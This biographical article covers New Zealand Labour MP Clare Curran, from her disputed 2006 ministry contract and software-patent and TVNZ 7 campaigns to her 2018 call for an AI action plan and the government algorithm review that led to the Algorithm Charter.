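# Clare Curran: New Zealand Labour MP and Minister for Government Digital Services

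## From union communications to Labour's technology spokesperson

Clare Curran is a former New Zealand politician who was the Labour MP for Dunedin South from 2008 to 2020. From October 2017 to August 2018 she was also the country's first Minister for Government Digital Services, responsible for how government uses technology to deliver services. Her statements on artificial intelligence matter mainly because she held that post. As minister, she called for an AI action plan and an ethical framework in May 2018. She and the Minister of Statistics also commissioned a review of the algorithms that government agencies were using. She lost the portfolio that August over a meeting she had not declared.

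Curran came to Parliament at 48. In *Maiden speech from Clare Curran*, she said she had worked in communications for 20 years, first as a journalist and then in public relations. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Strong campaign overcame nomination cloud for solid win*, she spent 14 years in Australia, six of them as media officer for the Australian Council of Trade Unions, the national union federation. In 2002 she moved back to Dunedin, the South Island city where she grew up, and ran her own public relations firm, Inzight Communications. The firm specialised in environmental and social justice campaigns, according to her official biography, Digital.govt.nz's *Hon Clare Curran*. Her earlier work on climate change communications in Australia led to the contract that first put her name in the national news.

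### The 2006 contract at the Ministry for the Environment

Curran first approached the ministry for work in late 2005 or early 2006, according to a State Services Commission briefing summarised in Scoop's *Report On Selection Process For Clare Curran*. (The Commission oversaw the public service and its neutrality.) She got the job in May 2006, after David Parker, the Labour minister responsible for climate change, suggested her to senior officials. He knew her through work she had done for him in his role as a Labour MP.

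A hostile opinion column in the NZ Herald gives the most detailed chronology, taken from the appendices to the Commission's later report. Parker mentioned her name to officials on 11 May. On 15 May he phoned Curran to tell her so, and his private secretary emailed the ministry to repeat the suggestion. Later that day the secretary wrote again to say that hiring someone else would be no problem. Curran had three meetings in Wellington on 18 and 19 May and verbally agreed a contract on 22 May. The contract was worth $29,400 and ran to 28 July. She was to write a communications plan for climate change policy and prepare media work and information material. In June the private secretary tried to arrange a meeting between Curran and the ministry's new chief executive, Hugh Logan, and described her in the email as Parker's "right-hand woman". In late July the ministry told her it would not renew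 the contract.

This became public in November 2007, when Erin Leigh, a former contractor at the ministry, told the media that the appointment was political interference. When the Environment Minister, Trevor Mallard, answered questions in Parliament, he relied on the ministry's advice that it had compared three quotes before choosing Curran. It had not done so, and Logan apologised for the advice. The Commission then opened a formal investigation. According to Scoop's *Terms of Reference for Curran Investigation*, it covered the circumstances of the decision to hire her and how far the ministry had identified and managed any conflict of interest.

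Iain Rennie, the deputy commissioner, interviewed 17 people under oath. He found no evidence that Parker had directed the ministry to hire Curran, but he faulted the ministry for never checking for potential conflicts of interest, although it was hiring a Labour activist whom a Labour minister had recommended. The NZ Herald quoted his view that the absence of any apparent conflict in her work was "more a matter of good luck rather than good management". The ministry's contracting was generally sloppy, and 84 per cent of its contracts worth between $10,000 and $50,000 in 2006–07 had not gone to tender. Rennie praised Curran's performance.

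The State Services Commissioner, Mark Prebble, published his conclusions in *SSC On Clare Curran investigation* on 20 December 2007. He wrote that the ministry had retained "a person of merit, with no unmanageable conflicts" for an appropriate job on appropriate terms, but that it should have done more to maintain the perception of neutrality.

Logan resigned a few hours before the report came out, but the record only partly supports the idea that the report caused his resignation. He was not yet at the ministry when it hired Curran, and he had spent months dealing with another affair, in which the ministry had removed its communications manager, Madeleine Setchell, because her partner was press secretary to the leader of the opposition. Prebble denied a direct link with the Curran report, and Logan told the NZ Herald that the ministry needed a fresh start after "a rough few months".

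The opposition National Party did not accept the findings. In *Curran inquiry findings 'incomprehensible'*, its state services spokesman, Brownlee (2007), said Parker was in the affair "up to his eyeballs". The Herald columnist complained more specifically that the body of Rennie's report left out a condition in the secretary's second email, which welcomed other candidates only if they were similarly placed and could do the work at low cost. The point is fair, though a ministry acting under orders would be unlikely to have let the contract lapse after ten weeks. The most persuasive criticism came from the blogger at No Right Turn, who had read the whole report. In *A very bad report* (2007), he accepted that Curran had behaved professionally but objected to the Commission's tolerance of Parker. A chief executive has to keep on good terms with the minister, so even a minister's suggestion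 puts pressure on a decision that the law reserves to officials.

### Taking Dunedin South

New Zealanders cast two votes, one for a party and one for an MP to represent their local district, called an electorate. Dunedin South had been a safe Labour electorate for decades, so the party's nomination largely decided who became the local MP. By late 2007 Curran represented Otago-Southland on Labour's ruling council. The sitting MP, David Benson-Pope, had held the seat since 1999 but had resigned from Cabinet in July 2007 over misleading statements about Setchell's removal. Both leading contenders for the nomination, Curran and Benson-Pope, had therefore been involved in a controversy involving the same ministry.

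Two union officials also stood, Don Pryde, president of the Engineering, Printing and Manufacturing Union, and Keith McFadyen of the Public Service Association. The Otago Daily Times' *MP faces challenge for seat* explained beforehand that seven votes would decide the selection. Party headquarters supplied three panel members, the local electorate committee supplied two, the members in the room elected one more, and the delegates present shared a single vote. Headquarters therefore needed only one more vote for a majority. Curran won on 2 February 2008. She told the NZ Herald she had argued that Labour "needs to show it can do renewal".

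How much of the victory was Curran's own doing is unclear. The Otago Daily Times' *Benson-Pope may stand* reported that headquarters staff were there to make sure Benson-Pope, the incumbent, lost, and that some support shifted at the last minute. He considered running as an independent but decided against it. In *Curran wins Dunedin South nomination* (2008), Kiwiblog could not recall another successful challenge to a sitting Labour MP in recent history.

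Curran entered Parliament at the general election of 8 November 2008, though some accounts give 2011, the year she was first re-elected. *Official Count Results -- Dunedin South* (electionresults.govt.nz, 2008) lists 19,199 votes for her and a majority of 6,449. Her majority fell to 4,175 in 2011, when National also won more party votes than Labour in the electorate, and rose to 8,717 in 2017.

### Software patents

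Curran won her seat at the election that put Labour out of office, and she spent the next nine years in opposition. She became the party's spokesperson on communications and information technology and later took on broadcasting as well. Opposition MPs can rarely change a law, but they can make a government disclose information. They can put written parliamentary questions to ministers, who must answer accurately. They can also request information from ministers and agencies under the Official Information Act 1982, as any citizen or resident can. Ministers and agencies must release the information unless the Act gives a reason to withhold it, and an Ombudsman investigates complaints.

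Her most successful campaign concerned a clause in a rewrite of patent law. The Patents Act 1953 did not mention computer programs, and since a 1994 ruling the patent office had allowed patents on programs that produced a commercially useful effect. In 2010 Parliament's Commerce Committee recommended a clause stating that "a computer program is not a patentable invention". In August 2012 the Commerce Minister, Craig Foss, proposed limiting the ban to patents that related to a computer program "as such". European law uses the same words, which allow patents on inventions that happen to run on software. Foss argued that the committee had never meant to exclude those inventions.

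Curran objected that nobody could tell what "as such" covered. In *Labour amendment looks to fix patent loophole*, Curran (2012) warned that the courts would have to work it out and that the wording would have "a chilling effect on the software industry". Her rival amendment, published in *Patents Bill* (Curran, 2012), kept the ban but replaced Foss's qualification with a sentence allowing patents on inventions that use an embedded program, such as the software inside a camera or a washing machine. The amendment resolved less than she suggested, because it did not define "embedded" and her press statement left the government to settle the boundary case by case.

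In the debate of 12 September 2012, she compared code to music and books and argued that patents would stop development because new software has to build on existing software. She also praised New Zealand's game studios, which earned 99 per cent of their sales revenue from exports. *NZ Patents Bill Second Reading Debate* (2012), a post on the patent attorney's blog Patentology, cited that figure and asked how a ban at home would help if the customers are in America and Europe, where software patents exist. The objection is stronger for sales abroad than for writing code in New Zealand, since a patent binds only in the country that grants it.

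Labour, the Greens and New Zealand First spoke in favour of her version, but together they had 56 of 121 seats. The bill then stalled for months. In May 2013 Foss proposed a definition under which a claim relates to a program "as such" if its "actual contribution" lies solely in being a computer program. He took the test from an English court judgment and attached two examples. A washing machine that cleans better because of a new program on its chip can qualify for a patent, because the contribution is the improved washing. A program that fills in standard legal documents from a user's answers cannot, because only the program is new. Software companies and the Institute of IT Professionals welcomed the change. Curran called it "a backdown" in Computerworld New Zealand's *Patents Bill amended to clarify software issue*, while Foss described it as "enrichment".

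Parliament passed the bill in late August 2013, and Curran (2013), in *Govt back down hailed by software industry*, claimed "a major win". Her claim was partly justified. The pressure had forced the minister to define his terms, and Kiwiblog's *A good move from the Govt on patents* (2013), written by a supporter of the government's approach, gave her some of the credit. But the law adopted Foss's structure and kept the two words she had opposed. The patent office later granted what the law firm AJ Park, in *New Zealand patent office issues first software patent under new law*, described as the first software patent under the Act.

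### The closure of TVNZ 7

The broadcasting campaign failed. TVNZ 7 was an advertising-free channel run by the state-owned broadcaster TVNZ, and it mostly showed current affairs, arts and other local programmes. The previous Labour government had provided $79 million over six years for TVNZ 7 and a sister channel, including $70 million from a special TVNZ dividend. In April 2011 the Broadcasting Minister, Jonathan Coleman, confirmed that this funding would stop in mid-2012. He said the government had no money to spare and expected a dividend from TVNZ. RNZ's *Govt accused of abandoning public service TV* (2011) reported that the government's new policy was to fund content rather than channels.

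Curran argued that commercial television in a small country could not serve a diverse population, and that a TVNZ stripped of its public duties would be easier to sell. In the Otago Daily Times article *No talks about selling TVNZ*, she said National was planning "to sell the family silver, by stealth". Coleman denied any such talks, and the state still owned TVNZ when National left office in 2017. Her argument about commercial television has held up better. Labour built on it before the 2011 election, when Curran promised a new public broadcaster combining elements of TVNZ 7 and Radio New Zealand.

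She also attacked the evidence behind the decision. In 2012 Coleman admitted he had been wrong to give the channel's weekly audience as 207,000. Curran (2012), in *26 more days to Save TVNZ 7*, accused him of manipulating the figures, which he denied, and quoted a Cabinet paper from February 2011 that put the audience at about 2.1 million. The two figures are not comparable, because the larger one covered both channels and counted anyone who had watched at least one programme. The Cabinet paper does show that ministers had looked at options for the channel's future before they let the funding run out.

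Her last attempt to save TVNZ7 was a member's bill, which an MP proposes without the government's backing. It would have made TVNZ pay for a foundation to run a non-commercial channel. Such bills reach the House by ballot, and Trevett and Shuttleworth reported in *Last attempt to save TVNZ7* that 57 were in the draw. The blogger Pete George, who supported the channel, complained in NBR's *NZ politics daily public broadcasting strangled by Labour National* that she should have tried this a year earlier, and it is hard to disagree. TVNZ switched off TVNZ7 at midnight on 30 June 2012. Days before, campaigners had given Curran a petition with just over 36,000 signatures. Curran said the government's majority on the Commerce Committee refused to hear the petitioners.

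### Nine years in opposition, then four portfolios

In a speech to an internet conference, *Hon Clare Curran's address to Nethui 2017*, Curran (2017) called this period her "nine year digital apprenticeship" and listed other fights. She had opposed a plan to raise the cost of broadband over the old copper lines while most households still could not get fibre. She had also opposed TICSA, a law that requires telecommunications companies to keep their networks open to lawful surveillance, and she considered it unfinished business. She and MPs from National, the Greens and New Zealand First set up a cross-party internet forum, which ran seminars for members and for a time got some committee hearings streamed online.

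After the 2017 election, Labour formed a coalition with New Zealand First, supported by the Greens. On 26 October 2017, Curran joined Cabinet, the group of senior ministers who collectively decide government policy. Other ministers hold portfolios outside Cabinet and do not regularly attend its meetings. Curran became Minister of Broadcasting, Communications and Digital Media and Minister for Government Digital Services, a new post. She was also Associate Minister for ACC, the state accident insurance scheme, and Associate Minister of State Services with responsibility for open government, the policy of publishing official information and letting citizens take part in decisions.

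## The call for an AI action plan and ethical framework

Curran gave her first keynote as a minister at NetHui in November 2017, two weeks into the job. She mentioned AI only briefly, listing it with robotics and self-driving vehicles among the technologies that a future Chief Technology Officer would cover in a national roadmap. She discussed data mostly as a matter of digital rights, by which she meant privacy, free expression, protection from mass surveillance and a say in what others do with personal information.

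Curran was careful about what she promised. She called algorithmic transparency, which means letting people see how an automated system reaches its results, "a concept that needs exploring", and said the government would "explore the merits of a digital bill of rights". By early 2018 she was leading work on the bill, according to *New Zealand's vision for a more inclusive government*, a GovInsider interview. In the interview, she also expressed concern about the government's Social Investment Unit, which used data analysis to target spending on social services. She thought the data could do some good but might end up "stigmatising people", since a system that picks out families likely to need help also labels them. She was also worried about Facebook, Google and Amazon, which she called "vacuum cleaners of data" with algorithms that nobody could see into. She wanted to regulate how companies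 use data to target customers, and said that citizens should at least know more about what these firms collect.

In February 2018 Curran hosted ministers from the Digital 7 (D7), a group of governments with advanced online public services. Canada and Uruguay joined Estonia, Israel, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom at that meeting. The ministers set up a working group on digital rights, which New Zealand would lead towards a "multi-national framework", Curran announced in Scoop's *Leading digital nations put digital rights at the heart of their agenda*. According to Business Chief's *The D7*, the group would consider whether citizens should have a right to know how AI had reached decisions about them, a more specific idea than any in the NetHui speech.

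By the middle of the year the D7 countries were mapping the state of digital rights at home, but the framework does not seem to have appeared. The group later admitted Mexico, Portugal and Denmark and became the Digital Nations. The New Zealand Government's *The Digital Nations* lists nine principles for members, from open standards to digital skills, but digital rights are not among them.

### The statement of 2 May 2018

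When she launched a report on AI on 2 May 2018, Curran called for an action plan and an ethical framework. She said in the New Zealand Government's *Government will move quickly on AI action plan* (2018) that their purpose was to "educate and upskill people". The ethical framework would give people "the tools to participate in conversations" about AI. This is an unusual purpose, since an ethical framework normally sets out principles for those who build and use a technology. Curran did not propose any such principles, and she gave no deadline, budget or lead agency.

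The report was AI Forum New Zealand's *Shaping a Future New Zealand* (2018). The AI Forum brings together companies, universities and government agencies. Its backers for this project included Google, IBM, Microsoft, the bank ANZ and the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE). The researchers interviewed 46 people who worked with AI and surveyed firms that were using it or considering it. Even in that group, only 36 per cent said their company's board was discussing AI. Government agencies' use of AI was patchy and uncoordinated, and the country had no national AI strategy.

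Newspapers reported the forecast that AI could raise GDP by up to $54 billion by 2035. The consultancy Sapere estimated how fast 18 industries would grow with and without AI doing some of their jobs, then phased in the difference over 20 years. It assumed that workers whose tasks were automated would move to equally productive work. The forum called this assumption crucial. It is also generous, given an OECD finding, cited by the forum itself, that New Zealanders who lose their jobs suffer larger drops in earnings than displaced workers elsewhere. The forum still concluded that AI would not cause mass unemployment, because it estimated that the jobs lost to AI over 40 years would equal only 10 per cent of normal job creation and destruction.

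The recommendations covered a national strategy, public awareness, faster adoption by business, access to data, the supply of AI specialists, and law and ethics. Only the proposals on law and ethics dealt mainly with possible harm. In them, the forum suggested formalising its own working group, an awkward choice given the forum's backers. The forum also warned that regulating too early could make the country less competitive.

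Curran said New Zealand was "lagging behind comparable countries". She was right about strategy and spending, but the country was not obviously behind in its ability to use AI. Canada had budgeted C$125 million for AI in 2017, Singapore had promised up to S$150 million over five years, and France had just announced €1.5 billion over four. But the forum also cited an index by the consultancy Oxford Insights that ranked New Zealand's government ninth of 35 OECD countries for AI readiness. Curran mentioned the ranking in an interview with Hempleman, in *Artificial Intelligence*, and added that most other countries were grappling with the same problems.

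The risks she named were data bias, transparency, accountability, digital rights, the effect on the workforce, and ethical challenges to the legal and political systems. She gave no examples, but the forum gave several. On bias, it described how software that American judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending gave black defendants higher scores. On transparency, it cited ACC, New Zealand's accident insurer and one of Curran's responsibilities, which used a model to predict how long people would take to recover from injuries. When the media raised concerns in 2017, ACC explained what the model was for but not how it reached its predictions.

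### Adoption and ethics

In the same statement, Curran said New Zealand "must be at the forefront of AI adoption". She treated adoption as compatible with ethical protections, and told NBR (*Curran turns to Otago University for AI action plan*, 2018) that the country needed a framework to "maximise the potential of AI while still protecting all of our citizens". In her speeches, she linked the two through trust, arguing that people who know their rights are safe will be willing to deal with government online.

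In April 2018 the Immigration Minister suspended a pilot that used predictive software to decide which overstayers to deport first, Gibb reported in *Chance to lead ethical use of AI*. Settling the ethical questions beforehand might have prevented the suspension.

The two aims conflict in places, and Curran did not say which should take priority. AI systems learn from data, so the forum wanted agencies to release and share more of it. But *Digital revolution mustn't leave people behind* (Bushell-Embling, 2018) reports that Curran told IT professionals in July that she wanted "people being in control of their data". The forum also conceded that the decisions of deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of computation, are particularly hard to explain. An agency that must give reasons may have to choose a simpler and perhaps less accurate method, or wait for better tools, which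 is hard to reconcile with being at the forefront.

Curran discussed the ethics most fully in a mid-2018 speech to more than 300 data professionals, which Computerworld reported. She said that because computers process so much data so fast, a bad decision can now come sooner and do "far greater" damage. She asked how far the government should go in telling people that an algorithm is processing their data, which factors it considers and what decisions result. The question was practical because she had just announced the review of agencies' algorithms.

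In the same speech, Curran spoke of AI "predicting with near certainty what will happen next, from elections to evolution", which no system could do. She also said that 40 per cent of current jobs would not exist in a decade. This is hard to reconcile with the report she had launched in May, which forecast that AI would affect employment slowly and add little to the normal turnover of jobs.

In these statements, Curran did not mention autonomous weapons, cyberattacks that use AI, or loss of control, which is the possibility that a very capable AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and that people cannot stop it. The forum had given her little reason to raise loss of control. It confined its analysis to narrow AI, meaning systems that perform a specific task, and described AI with the full range of human abilities as still theoretical. It also complained that the public argument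 between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg over superintelligence was mystifying the subject.

It is harder to explain why Curran left out weapons and cyberattacks, because the forum had recommended that the government review its position on lethal autonomous weapons and give AI a strong place in the national cybersecurity strategy. The government had recently revived a separate disarmament portfolio, which may be why she didn't address weapons. In the interview with Hempleman, she told the public that AI is something "we need to understand and not fear".

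### The University of Otago

The one concrete step in the May statement was a formal link with a centre for law and emerging technologies at the University of Otago, in Curran's home city. Two weeks before her statement, researchers there had suggested a regulator for predictive software in government, in Scoop's *Now is the time to consider a regulatory body* (2018). Their suggestion followed controversies at ACC, Immigration New Zealand and the Ministry of Social Development. The regulator could, for example, publish a complete list of the tools in use.

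Curran did not take up the idea of a regulator in her statement. The researchers got "an agreement in principle" to advise the government, according to the University of Otago's *Otago experts welcome invitation to work with Government on AI framework* (2018). The university formed a Centre for AI and Public Policy in response, under Colin Gavaghan, a lawyer, and James Maclaurin, a philosopher.

The arrangement cost the government nothing extra. Curran told NBR that an existing grant from the Law Foundation, a charity that funds legal research, would cover the policy framework. The foundation was contributing up to $432,217 to the Otago project. That is tiny compared with the French or Singaporean budgets and seems inconsistent with the talk of urgency, though the grant did leave the researchers free to disagree with ministers.

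Gavaghan told Gibb that the first priority was to find out which predictive systems government bodies were using and how they worked. In *AI technologies*, presented at a data conference that September, Gavaghan and Maclaurin pointed out that section 23 of the Official Information Act already gave New Zealanders a right to written reasons for official decisions about them. The harder problem was making those reasons useful, because most people lack the time and expertise to act on an explanation of an algorithm, and explanations given to individuals do little about harm to whole groups. Gavaghan and Maclaurin also doubted that keeping a human in charge was enough, because people supervising automated systems can lose concentration or start deferring to the machine.

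The project's main report on government use of AI, published in 2019, repeated the call for a regulator, according to Science Media Centre's *Government use of Artificial Intelligence*. It also recommended that agencies regularly test the accuracy of their algorithms and publish the results, according to Scoop's *Regulator needed to avoid risks in government AI use*. A report on AI and jobs and a book for general readers, *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence*, followed in 2021. The link also gave the government people to call on, and in 2021 the New Zealand Police chose Gavaghan to chair a panel of independent advisers on technology. However, the University of Otago's list of publications does not include an ethical framework for the government.

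### What became of the plans

On 14 May 2018, officials told Curran and the Minister of Statistics in a briefing that MBIE and the Department of Internal Affairs had begun preparing an AI action plan to carry out the AI Forum's recommendations (New Zealand Government, *Review of Government Algorithms*, 2018). Curran met the forum in early July to discuss its findings, according to AI Forum New Zealand (2018). She lost the portfolio in August, and Megan Woods held it by the end of October.

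In January 2019, the government was still describing the plan as under way, and AI Forum New Zealand's *No Fate But What We* (2019) counted 18 countries that had released some form of national strategy. Scoop's *AI Forum research provides a policy framework for NZ* (2019) reported that the forum produced its own policy framework that September, with MBIE's support. In November, the government and the World Economic Forum started a project on how to regulate AI. The Department of Internal Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) workshop to start national conversation* (2019) presented the project as the start of a national conversation, although Curran had invited New Zealanders to join much the same conversation 18 months earlier.

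Curran's action plan, which officials began in 2018, was not delivered. New Zealand published its first national AI strategy in July 2025, under a National-led government. It was the last OECD country to do so, according to RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025).

The 2025 strategy resembles the economic half of her statement. MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* promises a "light-touch, principles-based policy", estimates that AI could add $76 billion to GDP by 2038, and expresses concern that 68 per cent of smaller firms have no plans to use it. Critics told RNZ that it was "worryingly light" on ethics. The government handled its own use of AI separately, issuing updated guidance on generative AI for the public service in February 2025, according to Buddle Findlay's *Government Releases New Zealand's First AI Strategy*,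 and appointing an expert panel in June to advise agencies. Alistair Knott, a founding member of the Otago centre, noted in *NZ's AI Strategy* that the strategy did not mention the panel.

Other groups have produced only parts of the ethical framework Curran called for. An AI Forum working group that included Knott published a set of AI principles in March 2020, and agencies have been signing the Algorithm Charter, a voluntary set of commitments, since July 2020. Neither equips ordinary people to take part in decisions about AI, which was the purpose Curran gave her framework. In August 2026, the New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* (2026) still recommended work on public understanding of AI, along with a national approach to assessing its risks. The commission also asked for a register of public-sector algorithms, much like the list the Otago researchers had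 proposed in 2018, and an AI Safety Institute to evaluate AI systems.

Parliament has not passed a digital bill of rights, and no draft seems to have been published. Curran had promised at NetHui only to explore the idea, and parts of her list became law through privacy legislation instead. The bill that became the Privacy Act 2020 strengthened the Privacy Commissioner's powers and made it compulsory to report harmful data breaches. A 2025 amendment, described in Scoop's *Privacy Amendment Bill*, requires organisations to take reasonable steps to tell people when collecting their information from someone else. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission argues that the country does not need an entirely new framework, because human rights law and the Treaty of Waitangi already provide the foundation.

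Labour returned to the subject in September 2026 with its *AI in New Zealand's Interests Action Plan*. The party proposed an online safety regulator with a remit wider than the planned ban on social media for under-16s. Its election policy, *AI in New Zealand's Interests*, would also put an Office of AI inside the prime minister's department. The policy covers matters that Curran's statements on AI had not, such as paying creators when AI uses their work.

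## The review of government algorithms and what it led to

A few weeks before Curran called for an ethical framework, RNZ revealed that Immigration New Zealand had been running a pilot for 18 months to profile overstayers, people who remain in the country without a valid visa. Staff looked at which kinds of overstayer had committed crimes or left hospital bills unpaid, then used those patterns to decide whom to deport first. Everyone they ranked was already liable to deportation, but the agency could remove highly ranked people quickly instead of prosecuting them or letting them apply again for a visa. The Immigration Minister, Iain Lees-Galloway, heard about the pilot from RNZ on the morning the story ran.

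The Immigration Minister suspended the profiling programme on 9 April 2018. In RNZ's *Immigration Minister puts controversial profiling programme on hold* (2018), he rejected talk of a sophisticated algorithm and called the tool "a spreadsheet that they put some information into". Thomas Lumley, a professor of biostatistics at the University of Auckland, thought this made matters worse. In *The Immigration NZ model* (2018), Lumley explained that the spreadsheet added up points across categories, with little weighting for how much each one mattered. He accepted that a model might make better decisions than individual officers, but only if it was well built and preferably audited. Deportations had risen from 564 in 2016 to 827 in 2017, and Immigration NZ could not identify any significant change from the pilot.

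Accounts differed on whether the model used ethnicity. RNZ's first report listed it among the model's data, but Lees-Galloway said officials had assured him that race and nationality were not criteria. Lumley noticed that the agency had at first said unambiguously that it used country of origin, but the spreadsheet it released did not include it. Either the first statement was wrong or someone had changed the spreadsheet.

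In July, RNZ's *Immigration dumps controversial deportation analytical tool* (2018) described documents that cast doubt on the denials. One pilot had targeted Indian students, and a regional compliance team ranked its cases each week using a points matrix that included being Indian as a criterion. Immigration New Zealand replied that the Privacy Commissioner had found no racial profiling in the tool under discussion. By then the agency had scrapped the pilot and the spreadsheet. The matrix and the spreadsheet appear to have been separate, so the minister's assurance may have been accurate about the spreadsheet without covering the matrix that staff were using.

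### How ministers commissioned the review

On 7 May 2018, Curran met James Shaw, the Minister of Statistics, and the ministers of justice and social development to discuss digital and data issues that cut across their portfolios, including agencies' growing use of algorithms. A week later, officials sent Curran and Shaw a proposal. In the briefing, which the government later released, they warned that there was "no centralised record" of agencies' algorithms or of the decisions those algorithms supported.

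The proposal came from Liz MacPherson, head of the statistics agency Stats NZ, and Colin MacDonald, head of the Department of Internal Affairs. MacPherson was also Government Chief Data Steward, leading data practice across government, and MacDonald was Government Chief Digital Officer, with the same role for digital technology. They suggested that ministers commission them to do the work in those roles. They would start with core agencies, report back by the end of July and include more agencies later. They also supplied a draft press release.

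Curran and Shaw announced the review on 23 May in the New Zealand Government's *Government to undertake urgent algorithm stocktake* (2018). Curran linked it to her AI action plan and the D7's work on digital rights. Shaw explained how agencies used algorithms and why people needed confidence in them. His examples were software that helps allocate donated organs and modelling that makes roads safer, neither of which had caused the recent controversies.

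Neither the announcement nor the released text of the briefing mentions the immigration case, so any connection is a guess based on the timing. How much of the initiative was Curran's is also unclear. She took part in the meeting on 7 May, commissioned the work jointly with Shaw and put her name to the announcement. Officials designed and carried out the review, and the briefing does not record who first suggested it.

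### What the agencies reported

Officials questioned 14 agencies in June and July. They had promised the first stage by August but published it in October, after Curran had lost the portfolio. Stats NZ's *Algorithm Assessment Report* (2018) focused on operational algorithms, which it defined as analytical processes that result in or materially inform decisions with a significant effect on people. It described algorithms for research and policy only in general terms, and gave a few examples of business rules, which are simple instructions that leave little room for discretion.

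Officials compared the answers with six principles that the Privacy Commissioner and the Chief Data Steward had published in May. Agencies should:

- deliver a clear public benefit
- be transparent
- understand the limits of their analysis
- keep human oversight
- use suitable data
- remember the people behind the data.

Three-quarters of the agencies described their operational algorithms online, but some descriptions were highly technical and many were hard to find unless the reader already knew what to look for. Few agencies regularly reviewed algorithms once they were in use. Only a minority had a formal process for considering an algorithm's limitations during development, and none of the material they supplied mentioned consulting the people the algorithm would affect.

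People made almost all the significant decisions. Automation mostly worked in the applicant's favour. The Department of Internal Affairs, for example, approved about 40 per cent of passport renewals automatically and passed doubtful ones to staff. Stats NZ wrote that no agency had described a computer making a significant adverse decision without human oversight. But according to the same report, Inland Revenue could automatically collect unpaid child support through a person's bank or employer. Taking part of someone's wages is plainly a significant adverse decision, even though the law allowed it and the person first had a chance to settle the debt.

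Most agencies expected to develop algorithms that use AI. Five did not, and one was unsure. Stats NZ warned that such systems would be harder to explain and that agencies could not take human oversight for granted.

The review relied on what agencies chose to report, and the two agencies running it were among the 14. It lists four Immigration New Zealand algorithms, including software that rates the risk of visa applications. It does not list the overstayer spreadsheet, which the agency abandoned while the review was under way. The spreadsheet would easily fit the definition of an operational algorithm, even if its arithmetic was crude, because it used points to influence who was deported.

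### The reconviction score

The Department of Corrections reported one operational algorithm, RoC*RoI (Risk of Reconviction and Risk of Re-imprisonment). It estimates the probability that a person will return to prison for a new offence within five years. It uses about 30 variables, such as age, sex, age at first offence, the number and seriousness of past convictions, time spent in prison and time since last release.

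The asterisk stands for multiplication. If someone has an 80 per cent chance of reconviction and, if reconvicted, a 50 per cent chance of going to prison, their score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The model predicts that 40 out of 100 people with that score will return to prison, but staff cannot tell from the score which people those will be.

The score can influence how closely staff supervise someone on a community sentence, whether a person qualifies for a rehabilitation programme, how secure a prison they go to and whether they get parole. Staff consider it alongside the opinions of case managers, probation officers and psychologists. Corrections defended the method by citing research in which even simple checklists predicted reoffending better than trained professionals did. This research is a good reason to use some kind of score, but the published case study gives no accuracy figures for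 this one.

Ethnicity is not a variable in the model, but leaving it out does not rule out bias. If police charge one group more often than another for the same conduct, members of that group will accumulate more convictions and higher scores. Corrections had faced the question of bias before. According to Bocacao's master's thesis at Victoria University of Wellington, *Unified Guidance Is All You Need* (2026), a probation officer had brought a claim on behalf of Ngāti Kahungunu, a Māori tribe, arguing that the model discriminated against Māori offenders. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims that the Crown has breached its 1840 treaty with Māori, reported on the claim in 2005. The case study does not mention the claim.

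Outside research can also show what an agency's own account leaves out. The police told the review about a questionnaire that officers use at the scene to judge the risk of further family violence. Bocacao cites a 2021 study in which fewer than half the people the questionnaire rated as moderate or high risk were involved in another incident within 24 weeks. Some of the other ratings may still have been right, since the study could not account for what police and other agencies did to prevent further violence.

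### From the assessment to the Algorithm Charter

Stats NZ recommended regular reviews, clearer public explanations, a way for agencies to consult outside experts, and more attention to Māori perspectives. It left a second, wider phase of the review for the government to decide on later.

New Zealand included the review in its 2018–2020 plan for the Open Government Partnership, an international scheme in which governments make commitments and independent researchers assess them. The partnership's *Review of Government Use of Algorithms* rated the commitment's ambition as low. A technology industry representative told the researcher that letting agencies identify their own algorithms was a minimal approach. Miriam Lips, a professor of digital government, pointed out that there was no full list and some important algorithms were missing. In August 2019, officials told the researcher they had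 "no capacity" to extend the work to AI, although Curran had presented the review as part of the government's response to AI.

Shaw continued the work after Curran left. In June 2019, officials planned to put options for a response to a group of digital and data ministers, according to data.govt.nz's *Commissioning the work*. A Stats NZ briefing shows that they released a draft charter for two months of public consultation, then asked Shaw to seek the other ministers' endorsement of a revised version. Shaw launched the Algorithm Charter in July 2020 with 21 signatories. The list in Scoop included Corrections and the Ministry of Social Development. The police and MBIE, the ministry that contains Immigration New Zealand, were not on the list but signed later.

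The commitments in data.govt.nz's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* largely follow the six principles of 2018. A signatory promises to explain how algorithms inform its decisions, build Māori perspectives into their development, consult the people they affect, manage bias in the data and arrange regular peer reviews. It must also give the public someone to contact and a way to challenge decisions.

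The Charter deliberately has no technical definition of an algorithm, on the grounds that a very simple algorithm can do as much harm as a complex one. The overstayer case supports this reasoning. In place of a definition, each agency rates how likely an unintended harm is and how serious it would be, and the combined rating determines how the Charter applies. The drawback is that agencies rate their own algorithms and have an interest in a low rating.

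The Open Government Partnership called the early results marginal. Academics and civil society groups told its researcher that the changes made after consultation reflected what agencies wanted rather than what the public had asked for, but they were pleased that the "watered down" version had attracted so many signatories. Māori critics objected that the Charter left out Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should control data about themselves. The Charter states that it cannot fully address the issue.

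### Did it change what agencies do?

The best evidence of the Charter's effect is data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021), which the consultancy Taylor Fry carried out for Stats NZ. By then the Charter had 27 signatories. Agencies had set up ethics committees, listed their algorithms and begun asking suppliers harder questions about how their models worked. Although the Charter was voluntary, some had chosen a simpler, less accurate model because people could oversee it more easily. The Ministry of Justice had published a list of its operational algorithms with the purpose and risk rating of each.

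Taylor Fry did not credit the Charter with every change, because agencies were adopting several data policies at once and some of the changes would probably have happened anyway. But it found that most agencies that published lists of algorithms would not have done so without the Charter. The government's next open government plan, quoted in Open Government Partnership's *Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use*, repeated the achievements without the caution about their cause. In that plan, the government promised more support for signatories. The partnership rated the plan's early results as moderate, one of the few signs of improvement.

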